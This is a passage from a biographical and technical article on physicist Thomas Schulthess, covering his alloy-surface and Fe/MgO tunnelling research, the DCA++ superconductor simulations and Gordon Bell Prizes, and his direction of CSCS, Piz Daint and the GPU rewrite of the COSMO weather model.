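# Thomas Schulthess: from physics at ETH Zurich to director of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre

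## Physics training and materials research in the United States, 1994 to 2008

Thomas Schulthess has directed the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of ETH Zurich, since October 2008. He also holds a chair in computational physics at ETH Zurich, where he earned his doctorate in 1994.

A supercomputer is a very large number of processors joined by a fast network to work on one problem together. In a weather simulation, for example, each processor takes one patch of the map, calculates how the weather there changes over a short time step, and then exchanges values with the processors handling neighbouring patches. Speed is usually measured in arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, and one petaflop/s is a quadrillion (10^15) such operations per second.

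Peak performance is the highest rate the hardware allows, with every arithmetic unit busy. Sustained performance is the rate a real program maintains. It is lower, often much lower, because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A program that sustains 0.5 petaflop/s on a machine with a peak of 2 petaflop/s runs at a quarter of the peak rate. The Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards every year for outstanding achievement in high-performance computing, has often gone to teams that raised the sustained performance of a scientific program.

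A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to compute the pixels of an image, which are all calculated the same way. It also suits simulations that apply one formula to millions of points, and the training of AI models.

### From Zurich to Oak Ridge

The Cray User Group's *Thomas C. Schulthess, Bio* gives the fullest dates for his early career. After his doctorate, Schulthess went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California as a postdoctoral fellow. In 1997 he moved to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, at first as a postdoctoral fellow in its Metals and Ceramics Division. He became a research staff member in 1999 and leader of the Computational Materials Sciences Group in 2002. From 2005 he also led the Nanomaterials Theory Institute at ORNL's nanoscience centre,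 and held both posts until he left in 2008.

In the press release on his appointment, CSCS said that his Oak Ridge group had 30 co-workers and that he had spent twelve years there. He was there for about eleven years, from 1997 to the autumn of 2008, and twelve is correct only if the first and last calendar years both count in full. CHPC's *Prof Thomas Schulthess*, a biography from a South African supercomputing conference, gives the vaguer but correct "over ten years".

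### The doctoral work: the surface of an alloy

His biographies also differ on the subject of his thesis. CHPC's biography and the Doron Prize's *Professor Thomas Schulthess* place it in surface physics, while the CSCS release describes a thesis on metal alloys. According to all three, he combined experiments with supercomputer simulations. His publications from 1994 suggest that both descriptions are right, because they concern the surface of an alloy. They include an experiment and a calculation on the same material.

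Schulthess (1994), in *Surface-composition of Ni-10at-percent-Al(111) in thermodynamic-equilibrium*, worked with E. Wetli and M. Erbudak to measure the surface composition of a nickel alloy in which one atom in ten is aluminium. Atoms migrate when the metal is hot, so the outermost layer can end up with a different mixture from the interior. The group fired helium ions at the surface. An ion loses more energy when it bounces off a light aluminium atom than off a heavier nickel atom, so the group could work out what the top layer contained from the energies of the returning ions. They found that it was 25 percent aluminium. The sample had to reach at least 800 °C to settle into this state, and afterwards the composition stayed the same between 700 and 1,000 °C. The group took special care with errors caused by sulphur collecting at the surface and by damage from the ion beam.

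Schulthess, Monnier and Crampin (1994), in *Effective cluster interactions at alloy surfaces and charge self-consistency*, tried to derive the surface composition from quantum mechanics alone. They used a layer version of the Korringa-Kohn-Rostoker method (layer KKR), which treats a crystal as a stack of atomic planes and calculates how electron waves scatter within each plane and then between planes. Unlike many methods, it does not need the structure to repeat in the stacking direction, so it suits surfaces and thin layers. The theory wrongly predicted that the aluminium would move completely to the surface. The error came from one term, the energy that an atom gains simply by being in the first plane. When they replaced that term with the difference between the surface energies of pure nickel and pure aluminium, the calculation gave the observed 25 percent. Tests on copper-nickel showed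 that adding up the energies of individual electrons is not a valid shortcut once charge can rearrange itself at the surface.

Schulthess continued to work on the problem at Oak Ridge. In *Segregation and Ordering at a Ni-10 at.% Al Surface from First Principles*, Schulthess and Monnier (1998) added a correction for the difference in charge around nickel and aluminium atoms. At 1,000 kelvin they found about 20 percent aluminium in the first plane, twice the share in the interior, which they counted as agreement with the ion experiments. The energy fell further when they let the atoms in the surface plane form a regular pattern.

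Problems of this kind drew him towards larger computers. In a 2011 interview with insideHPC he explained that his field has one accepted equation, the Schrödinger equation for many interacting electrons, and that it "suffers from the curse of dimensionality". The solution depends on three coordinates for every electron, so on a coarse grid of ten points per coordinate, two electrons need a million values and ten electrons need 10^30, more than any computer can store. Physicists therefore use approximations, and better algorithms and faster machines allow them to apply those approximations to more materials.

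### Electrons tunnelling through magnesium oxide

Of Schulthess's early papers, *Spin-dependent tunneling conductance of Fe|MgO|Fe sandwiches* has the clearest practical importance. In it, Butler, Zhang and colleagues (2001) calculated how much current crosses two iron layers separated by a few atomic planes of magnesium oxide. William Butler, Xiaoguang Zhang and Schulthess worked at Oak Ridge, and the fourth author, James MacLaren, worked at Tulane University in New Orleans.

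Magnesium oxide is an insulator, and in classical physics no electron with ordinary energy could cross it. In quantum mechanics, an electron can tunnel through a thin enough layer because its wave fades exponentially inside the insulator and a little of it emerges on the far side.

Magnetism comes in through spin, a property of the electron that can point in one of two directions. In iron, more electrons have one spin direction than the other, and physicists speak of majority and minority electrons. An electron generally keeps its spin while it tunnels. If both iron layers have the same magnetisation, a majority electron from the left arrives as a majority electron on the right. If one layer has the opposite magnetisation, the same electron arrives as a minority electron, and it needs a minority state to enter. The size of the effect is the tunnelling magnetoresistance, which *Effect of interface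 states on spin-dependent tunneling in Fe/MgO/Fe tunnel junctions* defines as

$$\mathrm{TMR} = \frac{G_P - G_{AP}}{G_{AP}}$$

where $G_P$ is the conductance with parallel magnetisations and $G_{AP}$ the conductance with opposite ones. A ratio of 200 percent means that three times as much current flows in the parallel arrangement.

Most earlier theories explained the ratio by the number of electron states in each metal at the relevant energy, and assumed that the insulator impeded all electrons equally. Butler and colleagues concluded from their calculation that this approach was "completely inadequate".

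They first needed to know where the atoms sit. A simulation of five iron planes alternating with five magnesium oxide planes put the iron atoms directly above oxygen atoms, 2.17 ångströms away, which lies between an earlier theoretical value of 2.3 and an experimental one of about 2.0. They then used layer KKR, the method Schulthess had used in Zurich, to find the electron states of the whole stack. Finally they calculated the chance that each incoming electron state crosses the barrier, and added these chances up with a formula due to the physicist Rolf Landauer:

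$$G = \frac{e^2}{h}\sum_{k_\parallel,\,j} T(k_\parallel, j)$$

Here $e$ is the electron's charge, $h$ is Planck's constant and $T$ is the probability of transmission. The symbol $k_\parallel$ is the electron's sideways momentum, which the crystal conserves, and $j$ numbers the states with the same $k_\parallel$.

Electrons that hit the barrier head-on, with $k_\parallel = 0$, matter most when the barrier is thick. Iron has four states for these electrons in each spin direction. Physicists label the states by symmetry, meaning how the wave changes when rotated or reflected about the direction of travel.

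| State in iron | Majority electrons | Minority electrons | Fading in magnesium oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | yes | no | slowest |
| Δ5 (two states) | yes | yes | faster |
| Δ2 | no | yes | faster still |
| Δ2′ | yes | yes | fastest |

The Δ1 wave passes most easily because it is smooth across the plane of the layers. The other waves alternate between positive and negative as one moves sideways, and this additional oscillation makes a wave fade faster inside an insulator. In the simplest model the intensity falls as $e^{-2\kappa d}$ over a thickness $d$, with

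$$\kappa^2 = \frac{2m}{\hbar^2}(V - E) + k_\parallel^2$$

where $m$ is the electron's mass, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and $V - E$ is the energy that the electron lacks to get over the barrier. Any sideways variation adds to $\kappa$. Small differences in $\kappa$ then grow enormously with thickness. To take invented round numbers, if one wave keeps a quarter of its intensity in each atomic plane and another keeps a tenth, the first is about 1,500 times stronger after eight planes.

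When the two iron layers have parallel magnetisations, majority Δ1 electrons carry most of the current, because their wave decays slowly in the oxide and the second layer has a matching Δ1 state. When the magnetisations are opposite, these electrons cross the oxide just as well, but the second layer has no Δ1 state for them at that energy. Their wave keeps decaying inside the iron, and the electrons are completely reflected. Δ5 electrons can still enter the second layer, since both spin directions have Δ5 states, but few of them get through the oxide.

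Electrons that arrive at an angle complicate this account. Minority electrons can occupy states at the boundary between iron and oxide, and at some angles these interface states make it easier for them to cross the barrier. In very thin barriers they carry enough current to reduce the difference between the two magnetic arrangements. In thicker barriers the Δ1 electrons dominate the current, so the ratio rises with thickness. Butler and colleagues warned that the interface states depend strongly on the exact positions of the atoms. While the paper was in press, they learned of X-ray measurements that pointed to a partial layer of iron oxide at the boundary, but they expected most of their conclusions to hold. Their method also gave magnesium oxide an energy gap of 5.5 electronvolts, compared with 7.8 in experiments, so the calculated waves probably fade somewhat too slowly. The ranking of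 the states depends on their symmetry and is much less sensitive to that error.

The paper predicted a "large magnetoresistance" and plotted conductances for different thicknesses but did not state a percentage. Another group's calculation for the same sandwich, also from 2001, gave more than 1,000 percent for a thick barrier.

### From the calculation to read heads and memory

Industry then mainly used barriers of aluminium oxide, which is easy to grow without holes. That material is amorphous, so its atoms lack the regular lattice needed to sort electrons by symmetry. The prediction therefore gave experimenters a reason to try growing crystalline magnesium oxide, which was harder.

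In 2004, two groups, one led by Stuart Parkin and one by Shinji Yuasa, confirmed that a crystalline barrier can filter electrons by spin. *Prediction and Discovery of High Tunneling Magnetoresistance in Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, a 2005 conference talk by Butler, Zhang and colleagues, reported that the two experiments reached magnetoresistance ratios above 200 percent, with electrodes of iron or cobalt-iron. The titles of both experimental papers specify room temperature, at which commercial devices need to work. The ratios were far below 1,000 percent, as expected for real layers, which have flaws that the calculations left out.

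A disk drive stores data as small magnetised patches. In the read head, one magnetic layer keeps a fixed direction while the other turns in the field of the passing patch, and the drive reads the data from the resulting change in resistance. Magnetic random-access memory uses the same sandwich as a storage cell. The cell holds one binary value when the layers are parallel and the other when they are opposite, and it keeps that value without power. The slides *Resonant Spin-Dependent Tunneling Through Metallic Quantum Well States*, by Zhang, Lu and Pantelides, describe both devices as detecting the same drop in resistance when the two layers align. A higher ratio gives a clearer signal from a smaller patch or cell, and manufacturers of both devices later adopted magnesium oxide barriers for this reason.

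According to CHPC's biography, Schulthess contributed to a spintronics programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Spintronics is electronics that uses the electron's spin as well as its charge. The 2001 paper very probably belongs to that programme, since its acknowledgements list DARPA and the Department of Energy as sponsors of the work at Oak Ridge, and MacLaren had his own DARPA grant.

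It is harder to establish how much of the result is Schulthess's, because the four authors did not publish a division of labour. The paper's reference list offers a little evidence. Butler, Zhang and MacLaren had already studied iron with barriers of germanium, gallium arsenide and zinc selenide, in papers written without Schulthess in 1997 and 1999. The technique for calculating transmission comes from that earlier work. MacLaren was also the first author of the 1990 paper describing the layer KKR program, and Crampin, Schulthess's co-author in 1994, was the second. Schulthess joined an established line of research, bringing several years of experience with the same method and with the behaviour of atoms and charge at surfaces. He can fairly be called a co-author of the prediction, but Butler, who is the paper's first author and later presented the work, has the stronger claim to have led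 it.

After 2002, Schulthess built an "end-station for computational nanoscience" at Oak Ridge's nanoscience centre. He named it when insideHPC asked him in 2011 what he was proudest of. It was a set of simulation programs for visiting scientists, and the term comes from the instruments that visitors use for experiments at large X-ray and neutron facilities. He said that the team had invested heavily in algorithms and applications, and that some of the programs were among the best performers on petaflop-scale machines. During the same years he led the development of DCA++, the superconductor simulation that won the 2008 Gordon Bell Prize.

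## The superconductor code DCA++ and two Gordon Bell Prizes

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below its transition temperature. Its electrons form pairs, and all the pairs share one quantum state. A theory from 1957 explains how vibrations of the crystal hold the pairs together in metals such as lead and mercury. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide. Physicists have since found many related materials, called cuprates, some of which superconduct above 130 kelvin. The 1957 theory does not account for the cuprates, and there is still no agreed theory that does. In *The DCA++ Story*, a talk to a US government advisory committee, Schulthess (2009) said that nobody could predict the transition temperature of a known cuprate or design a new one, and that physicists only partly agreed on which features of the materials matter.

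### The Hubbard model

Cuprates contain flat layers of copper and oxygen in which the superconductivity arises. The two-dimensional Hubbard model reduces such a layer to a square grid with one site per copper atom. Its energy is

$$H = -t\sum_{\langle ij\rangle,\sigma} c^\dagger_{i\sigma}c_{j\sigma} + U\sum_i n_{i\uparrow}n_{i\downarrow}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are neighbouring sites and $\sigma$ is the electron's spin, up or down. The operator $c_{j\sigma}$ removes an electron from site $j$ and $c^\dagger_{i\sigma}$ adds one at site $i$, so together they describe a hop from $j$ to $i$. The energy $t$ sets how strongly electrons hop. The numbers $n_{i\uparrow}$ and $n_{i\downarrow}$ count the electrons of each spin on site $i$, and $U$ is the energy added when two electrons share a site.

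The model is easy to understand when one term is much larger than the other. If $t$ is much larger than $U$, electrons move freely and the model describes a metal. If $U$ is very large and there is one electron per site, hardly any electrons can move, and the material is an insulator with spins that alternate up and down from site to site, as experimenters see in undoped cuprates. Superconductivity appears after chemists remove between 5 and 25 percent of the electrons by doping the material with another element. In that range $U$ is about $8t$, and neither term is small enough to neglect.

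An exact solution is out of reach because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of sites. Each site can be empty or hold a spin-up electron, a spin-down electron, or both, so a grid of $N$ sites has $4^N$ states. That is 256 for 4 sites, 4.3 billion for 16 and about $10^{60}$ for 100. A visible crystal has around $10^{23}$ sites.

### A small cluster in an averaged medium

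The dynamical cluster approximation (DCA) treats a few sites of a grid in full and replaces the rest with an average. In *DCA++*, Hähner, Alvarez and colleagues (2019) describe the method as a loop that uses two quantities. The Green's function $G$ gives the amplitude for an electron inserted at one place and time to turn up at another. The self-energy $\Sigma$ describes how the other electrons alter that motion.

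1. The program starts with a guess for $\Sigma$, either zero or the result for a slightly higher temperature.
2. It divides the range of possible electron momenta into $N_c$ patches, one for each site of the cluster, and averages the Green's function of the whole grid over each patch:
$$\bar G(K) = \frac{N_c}{N}\sum_{\tilde k}\left[z-\varepsilon_0(K+\tilde k)-\Sigma(K)\right]^{-1}$$
where $K$ is the centre of the patch, $\tilde k$ the distance from it, $z$ the frequency and $\varepsilon_0$ the energy of an electron without interactions.
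3. It takes the cluster's own interactions back out, since they would otherwise count twice: $G_0' = [\bar G^{-1}+\Sigma]^{-1}$. This describes the medium around the cluster.
4. A quantum Monte Carlo calculation, which samples configurations at random, solves the cluster inside that medium. It yields the cluster's Green's function $G_c$ and a new self-energy $\Sigma = G_0'^{-1}-G_c^{-1}$. The program returns to step 2 and stops when $\Sigma$ changes by less than the statistical error.

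The method assumes that electrons influence each other mainly over short distances, so that $\Sigma$ hardly varies within a patch. Larger clusters make the method less dependent on this assumption, and for an infinite cluster the result would be exact.

### Two ways to speed up the Monte Carlo

Almost all the computing time goes into step 4. In 2008 DCA++ used the Hirsch-Fye method, which replaces the repulsion between electrons with a random field. The field takes one of two values at every site in every slice of "imaginary time", a mathematical coordinate whose length grows as the temperature falls. With 16 sites and 150 slices, there are 2,400 field values, and the Green's function is a 2,400 × 2,400 matrix, or 5.76 million numbers.

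At each step the program proposes to change one field value and accepts or rejects the change at random, with a probability that depends on a ratio of determinants. After an acceptance it must correct the whole matrix:

$$G_{k+1} = G_k + a_k b_k^{T}$$

where $a_k$ is a column of 2,400 numbers and $b_k^T$ a row. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change. The processor has to fetch every entry of the matrix from memory for just one multiplication and one addition, so it spends most of its time waiting.

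Delayed updates avoid most of that traffic. The program stores the columns and rows of many accepted changes and applies them together:

$$G_{k+1} = G_0 + [a_0|a_1|\dots|a_k]\,[b_0|b_1|\dots|b_k]^{T}$$

The amount of arithmetic is nearly the same, but it is now a multiplication of two matrices, in which the processor reuses each number many times after fetching it. Between these multiplications, the program calculates only the few up-to-date entries it needs to judge the next proposal. Schulthess put the gain at more than a factor of ten.

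Mixed precision gave a further speedup of almost a factor of two. Double precision stores a number in 64 bits, which is about 16 decimal digits, and single precision uses 32 bits, about 7 digits. The team ran the Monte Carlo part in single precision and kept the rest of the loop in double. The statistical error from random sampling is far larger than the rounding error, so the lost digits do little harm. With the same sequence of random numbers, the mixed-precision and double-precision versions gave identical results.

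The idea came from experiments with graphics processors, whose library for matrix operations supported only single precision at the time. On an NVIDIA 8800 GTS card, the updates ran 9 times faster than on an ordinary processor when the card did only the matrix multiplications, and 19 times faster when it did the entire update. The team therefore had to find out whether single precision was good enough. They compared transition temperatures from repeated runs and found that the choice of precision or chip mattered less than random variation between runs.

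### Filling 150,000 cores

The team used the prize-winning simulation to study how nanometre-scale disorder in real cuprates affects their transition temperature. They let the repulsion on each of the 16 sites be either $U$ or zero, which gives $2^{16}$ (65,536) possible arrangements. The program simulates a sample of these and averages their Green's functions before it updates the medium.

The machine was Jaguar, a Cray XT5 at ORNL with 150,176 processor cores. Each arrangement occupied 128 cores, and each core ran an independent random walk. Jaguar could therefore handle about 1,170 arrangements at once, just under 2 percent of the total. The cores needed to exchange data only when the program averaged their results, so the problem suited a very large machine. Using all the cores on one arrangement would have been much harder, because every random walk needs a warm-up period before its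 samples count, and adding more walks does not shorten it.

In double precision the program sustained 625 teraflop/s (0.625 petaflop/s) on 130,000 cores, 52 percent of their peak. In mixed precision it reached 1.35 petaflop/s on 150,000 cores. Most of the arithmetic in that run was in single precision, in which each core could complete eight operations per clock cycle instead of four, since two single-precision numbers fit in the space of one double-precision number. Jaguar's peak was therefore about 2.76 petaflop/s in single precision, compared with 1.38 petaflop/s in double precision, and the mixed-precision run's efficiency was roughly half, similar to that of the double-precision run.

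The team's prize submission gives a lower figure because Jaguar's new section was not ready. *New algorithm to enable 400+ TFlop/s sustained performance*, by Alvarez, Summers and colleagues, reports 409 teraflop/s on 49,000 cores of the older Cray XT4. Schulthess also compared the program with its 2004 predecessor, which sustained about 2 teraflop/s on a Cray X1. He attributed a factor of 300 to the hardware and at least 20 to better algorithms.

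### The people behind the code

Schulthess led the project and is the last of the paper's eleven authors. Gonzalo Alvarez, the first author, wrote the original version of DCA++ and showed that the algorithms would scale to about 50,000 cores. Michael Summers then completely rewrote the code. He had worked on Air Force command systems and artificial-intelligence machines in the 1980s, and called himself a "wannabe" quantum mechanic.

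Summers (2009) described the last weeks in *DCA++*. The team at first expected to use Alvarez's version for the competition, and the rewrite passed its acceptance tests only days before their short slot on the new machine. By then they had decided to run the Monte Carlo part in single precision. The change was difficult in the old version but "an afternoon's work" in the new one, where the compiler picked the right matrix routine automatically once the number type changed. Summers credited the switch with raising the rate from 0.7 to 1.35 petaflop/s. Running on 150,000 cores also exposed a weakness in how the cores combined their results, which the team fixed by changing a few lines of the rewrite. Alvarez's version never ran at a petaflop/s, though Summers had used it throughout to check his own.

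Thomas Maier had worked on the physics and the cluster method for years. Eduardo D'Azevedo probably came up with the delayed updates, which Schulthess's slides also call "Ed updates". Jeremy Meredith was first author of the study on graphics processors. The team also included Markus Eisenbach, Don Maxwell and Paul Kent of ORNL, and John Levesque and Jeffrey Larkin of Cray, which built the machine.

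### What holds the pairs together

In 2005, before DCA++ existed, Maier, Jarrell and colleagues, including Schulthess as third author, reported in *Systematic study of d-wave superconductivity in the 2D repulsive Hubbard model* that the model becomes superconducting at a temperature of about $0.023t$. They looked for d-wave pairs, the kind found in cuprates, whose wave is positive along one axis of the grid and negative along the other. A cluster of 4 sites gave $0.056t$ and one of 8 sites gave no transition, but clusters of 16 to 26 sites with suitable shapes agreed within the error. They could not rule out that the transition temperature would continue to fall slowly in larger clusters.

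They also had to choose $U = 4t$, half the usual value for cuprates, because of the sign problem. The wave function of electrons changes sign when two of them swap places, so a Monte Carlo calculation adds up positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. The number of samples needed grows exponentially as the cluster gets larger and the temperature falls, and a larger $U$ increases it further.

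In 2006 Maier and his co-workers analysed the interaction between paired electrons and concluded that spin fluctuations cause the pairing, acting as what physicists call a "glue". The spins around a spin-up electron tend to point down. This disturbance lasts for a while and can attract a second electron, much as a lattice vibration does in lead.

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who had proposed the Hubbard model for cuprates, objected in *Science* in 2007 that no glue was needed. He pointed to two strong interactions already known to be present. $U$ is more than 2 electronvolts, and the exchange coupling $J = 4t^2/U$, about 0.12 electronvolts, favours opposite spins on neighbouring sites. $J$ arises when an electron hops briefly onto an occupied site. The hop requires the large energy $U$, so it ends almost at once and the resulting attraction is effectively instantaneous. Anderson compared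 $U$ and $J$ to a mammoth and an elephant in a refrigerator, and any glue to a mouse.

The disagreement is thus about timing, which a simulation can test. Maier, Poilblanc and Scalapino (2008), in *Pairing Glue in the Hubbard and t-J Models*, calculated what share of the pairing comes from processes slower than a given frequency $\Omega$:

$$I(\Omega) = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\Omega}\frac{\phi_2(\omega)}{\omega}\,d\omega}{\phi_1(0)}$$

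where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the real and imaginary parts of the gap function, which describes the pairs. If Anderson were right, $I$ would stay small until $\Omega$ reached energies comparable to $U$. Instead it rose most of the way to 1 in the low range typical of spin fluctuations. It then stayed a little below 1 until the high energies came in, so an instantaneous part exists too, and it strengthens the pairing. Anderson's elephant was there, but it did the smaller share of the work.

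Schulthess did not co-write this reply, though he presented its result in his talks. I would not rely on the exact proportions, because the Hubbard calculation used an approximate solver instead of Monte Carlo and a cluster of 2 × 2 sites, the size that had more than doubled the calculated transition temperature in 2005. Maier, Poilblanc and Scalapino left open what the balance is in real cuprates.

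In a 2010 paper, Maier, Schulthess and others turned to stripes, which are lines where the missing electrons gather, separated by regions of alternating spins. Several experiments had found stripes in cuprates. The team imposed a stripe pattern on the model, and this raised the transition temperature, according to Schulthess's summary in *Electronic structure theory at the petascale and beyond* (2011). It is harder to determine whether the model forms stripes by itself, and whether it still superconducts when it does.

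### Does the model superconduct at all?

The model as written above probably does not superconduct at cuprate-like values. In *Absence of superconductivity in the pure two-dimensional Hubbard model*, Qin, Chung and colleagues (2019) used two methods with unrelated approximations and checked them against each other on narrow grids. With $U$ between about $6t$ and $8t$ and doping between 10 and 20 percent, they found that the electrons form stripes instead of a superconducting state, with only short-range pairing.

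This does not directly refute the 2005 result, which was for $U = 4t$, and Qin and colleagues stressed that they had not ruled out superconductivity elsewhere in the model. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (Roth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used neural networks to represent the wave function and found d-wave superconductivity at $U = 4t$ with one electron in six removed. At $U = 8t$ with one in eight removed, it found stripes and practically no superconductivity. The 2005 claim is therefore fairly well supported near the values the team used, but poorly supported as a statement about cuprates. Cluster size probably explains the difference. At one-eighth doping the spin pattern of the stripes repeats every 16 sites, which does not fit in a compact cluster of 16 or 26 sites, so stripes, the main state that competes with superconductivity,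 could not form.

Real cuprates also allow electrons to hop diagonally, with a strength $t'$ of about $-0.2t$. In *Coexistence of superconductivity with partially filled stripes in the Hubbard model*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2023) added this term and found strong superconductivity alongside stripes, over a doping range similar to that seen in experiments. For a while this seemed to rescue the model.

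The newest calculations make it less certain. Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, simulated grids of up to 1,024 sites with three types of wave function. With $t'$, they found strong stripes and weak or no superconductivity. Without it, stripes had the lowest energy on the largest grid, but a uniform superconductor was only $0.0006t$ per site higher, and on a grid of 256 sites it was slightly lower. These differences are smaller than the likely remaining error in the energies. Shang and Yang (2026), in *Multi-reference variational states resolve stripe selection and local d-wave pairing*, found that electrons pair up within the stripes when $t'$ is present, but they could not detect the coordination between pairs in different stripes that superconductivity requires. Their error margins still allow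 weak coordination.

### WL-LSMS and DCA+

A second program from the same circle, WL-LSMS, won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2009. Eisenbach led the work, and Schulthess, by then director of CSCS, was a co-author. Its purpose was to calculate how the magnetism of a material changes with temperature, starting from quantum mechanics. The LSMS part calculates the energy of a given arrangement of atomic magnets with a scattering method closely related to the KKR method of Schulthess's doctoral work. The WL part, named after the Wang-Landau algorithm, wanders through the arrangements and estimates how many of them have each energy $E$. From that number, $g(E)$, one sum gives the thermodynamics at any temperature $T$:

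$$Z(T) = \sum_E g(E)\,e^{-E/k_BT}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Many random walks can run side by side, so this program also scaled well. Schulthess listed it at 1.8 petaflop/s on 223,232 cores of the enlarged Jaguar in spring 2011, when DCA++ ran at 1.9.

DCA++ reached the final again in 2013 with a new algorithm called DCA+, most of which was developed by Peter Staar, a doctoral student of Schulthess at ETH Zurich. In the original method, the self-energy jumps at the border between two patches, so the result depends on how the patches are drawn. Two 16-site clusters with different shapes could give very different transition temperatures. Staar replaced the steps with a smooth function whose average over each patch matches the cluster's result, which removed most of this dependence. It also delayed the onset of the sign problem but did not solve it. According to OLCF's *Speed,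 algorithm improvements make team finalist for Gordon Bell Prize*, the team could now simulate 28 sites down to the transition temperature with realistic values, up from 8.

DCA+ sustained 15.4 petaflop/s on all 18,688 nodes of Titan, Jaguar's successor, which had a graphics processor in every node. This was a little under 60 percent of Titan's theoretical peak of about 27 petaflop/s. In an article for CSCS, Ulmer (2013) concluded that the program used almost the whole machine, but compared its speed with 17.59 petaflop/s, Titan's score in a standard benchmark. The largest simulations used 4,300 kilowatt-hours, about an eighth of what a comparable machine without graphics processors would have needed.

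Schulthess said that DCA+ reached a solution nearly 2 billion times faster than the old algorithm. Much more of that speedup came from delaying the sign problem than from the hardware, because the problem makes computing time grow exponentially and even a modest delay saves an enormous amount of computing. The 2013 prize went to another group from ETH Zurich, led by Petros Koumoutsakos, for a simulation of collapsing bubbles. Hähner and colleagues released DCA++ as open-source software in 2019. By then it also ran at several petaflop/s on Piz Daint, the CSCS machine with graphics processors.

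## Directing CSCS: graphics processors and the Swiss weather forecast

ETH Zurich announced Schulthess's appointment as director and professor on 25 September 2008, and he took over on 1 October. According to the announcement from CSCS (2008), he succeeded Marco Baggiolini, an immunologist and former president of the University of Lugano. Baggiolini had joined as co-director in early 2007 to strengthen the management after "a case of personnel unrest", and became acting director when his colleague left.

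CSCS then had about 40 employees, 15 of them scientists. It mainly runs supercomputers for researchers, who can use them for free if their project passes a scientific review. It also computes the forecasts for MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, and serves CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. By 2019 it had 114 employees, about 1,600 users and 130 research projects, according to Peretti-Pezzi's *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)* (2019).

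In 2009 the Swiss Parliament passed a national strategy for high-performance computing, which CSCS leads. A central part of it was a software programme, HP2C (High Performance and High Productivity Computing). Supercomputers were gaining speed mainly by adding processor cores, and many older programs could not use them efficiently. This waste was expensive because, according to CSCS's *HP2C* (2012), the largest machines needed about ten megawatts of power, and each megawatt cost about CHF 1.5 million a year.

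Schulthess had drafted HP2C in 2008 as a project of about CHF 4 million between CSCS and the University of Lugano. The Swiss University Conference proposed extending it nationwide and contributed about CHF 14.5 million, roughly 80 percent of the funding. That was about the annual electricity bill for one of the largest supercomputers. Thirteen research groups took part, working on topics from plasma physics to the extinction of the Neanderthals.

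In *Application readiness at CSCS*, Schulthess (2012) presented the HP2C programme as a continuation of his work on Jaguar, where DCA++ had shown how much a program could gain from new algorithms. HP2C paid for programmers inside the university groups, so the scientists remained responsible for their own codes. CSCS contributed specialists and test machines, including Tödi, a Cray with graphics processors that was installed in October 2011. Within eight weeks, 13 of 15 selected programs ran on its GPUs.

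The first gains were modest. In October 2012 Schulthess compared nodes containing two ordinary processors with nodes containing one ordinary processor and one GPU. With the GPU, a chemistry program ran 1.5 times faster and a solver for matrix problems 3 times faster. An earthquake simulation on 16 nodes did not speed up because its test problem was too small to make full use of that many GPUs.

### Piz Daint

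Piz Daint started in December 2012 as a Cray XC30 with ordinary processors. By November 2013 it had 5,272 nodes, each with one Intel processor and one NVIDIA K20X GPU, and a peak of 7.8 petaflop/s. The slides *Centro Svizzero di Calcolo Scientifico CSCS* list it as sixth in the world and first in Europe in that month's TOP500, and as fully operational from April 2014. CSCS added 1,256 nodes without GPUs later in 2014. From 2017, after an upgrade to NVIDIA P100 GPUs, its peak was about 29 petaflop/s. It was still Europe's largest supercomputer in 2018, according to *Near-global climate simulation at 1 km resolution* (Fuhrer, Chadha and colleagues, 2018).

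CHPC's biography credits CSCS with Europe's first "productive" GPU-accelerated supercomputer, in 2013. The claim depends heavily on the word "productive". Tödi was two years older, though CSCS had bought it for testing, and research centres in Barcelona and Bologna had opened smaller GPU clusters to scientists in 2011. A safer claim is that Piz Daint was Europe's fastest supercomputer in November 2013 and that most of its speed came from GPUs. The Swiss Foundation for the Doron Prize also cited CSCS's leading position in Europe when it honoured Schulthess in 2019 for his contributions to high-performance computing, as Sargent reported in *Executive Committee Member Thomas Schulthess wins 2019 Doron Prize*.

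### Why weather programs wait for memory

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture in each. One part of the model, called the dynamics, calculates how air flows between boxes. Another part, called the physics, covers processes too small for the boxes to capture, such as turbulence and the formation of raindrops.

The dynamics consists largely of stencils, formulas that combine the value at a grid point with the values at its neighbours. Schulthess's standard example measures how far a value $f$ differs from those around it:

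$$L_{i,j} = -4f_{i,j} + f_{i+1,j} + f_{i-1,j} + f_{i,j+1} + f_{i,j-1}$$

The processor has only one multiplication and four additions to do, so it mostly waits for memory, as it did in DCA++ before the delayed updates. Fetching the numbers also takes more energy than the arithmetic. In a 2016 talk, *Exascale computing*, Schulthess showed estimates of 20 picojoules for an operation on 64-bit numbers and 16,000 picojoules for a read or write in main memory.

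In his 2012 talk he gave timings for two pieces of code, one from the model's physics and one from its dynamics. Each made three memory accesses, but the physics example did 136 arithmetic operations and the dynamics example only 5. A GPU ran the physics 7.6 times faster than an ordinary processor and the dynamics 4.2 times faster, since GPUs have faster memory as well as more arithmetic units. But when he included the time for copying data to the GPU and back, the dynamics example took 1.7 seconds on the GPU, compared with 0.16 on the ordinary processor. Moving only the slowest routines to the GPU would therefore have been useless. The whole model had to run there so that the data could stay in the GPU's memory.

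### Rewriting COSMO

MeteoSwiss used COSMO, a regional model developed by a consortium of European weather services. It had about 250,000 lines of Fortran and was designed for the vector computers of the 1990s. Storing intermediate results and reading them back later made sense on those machines, but recalculating them is often faster on current chips.

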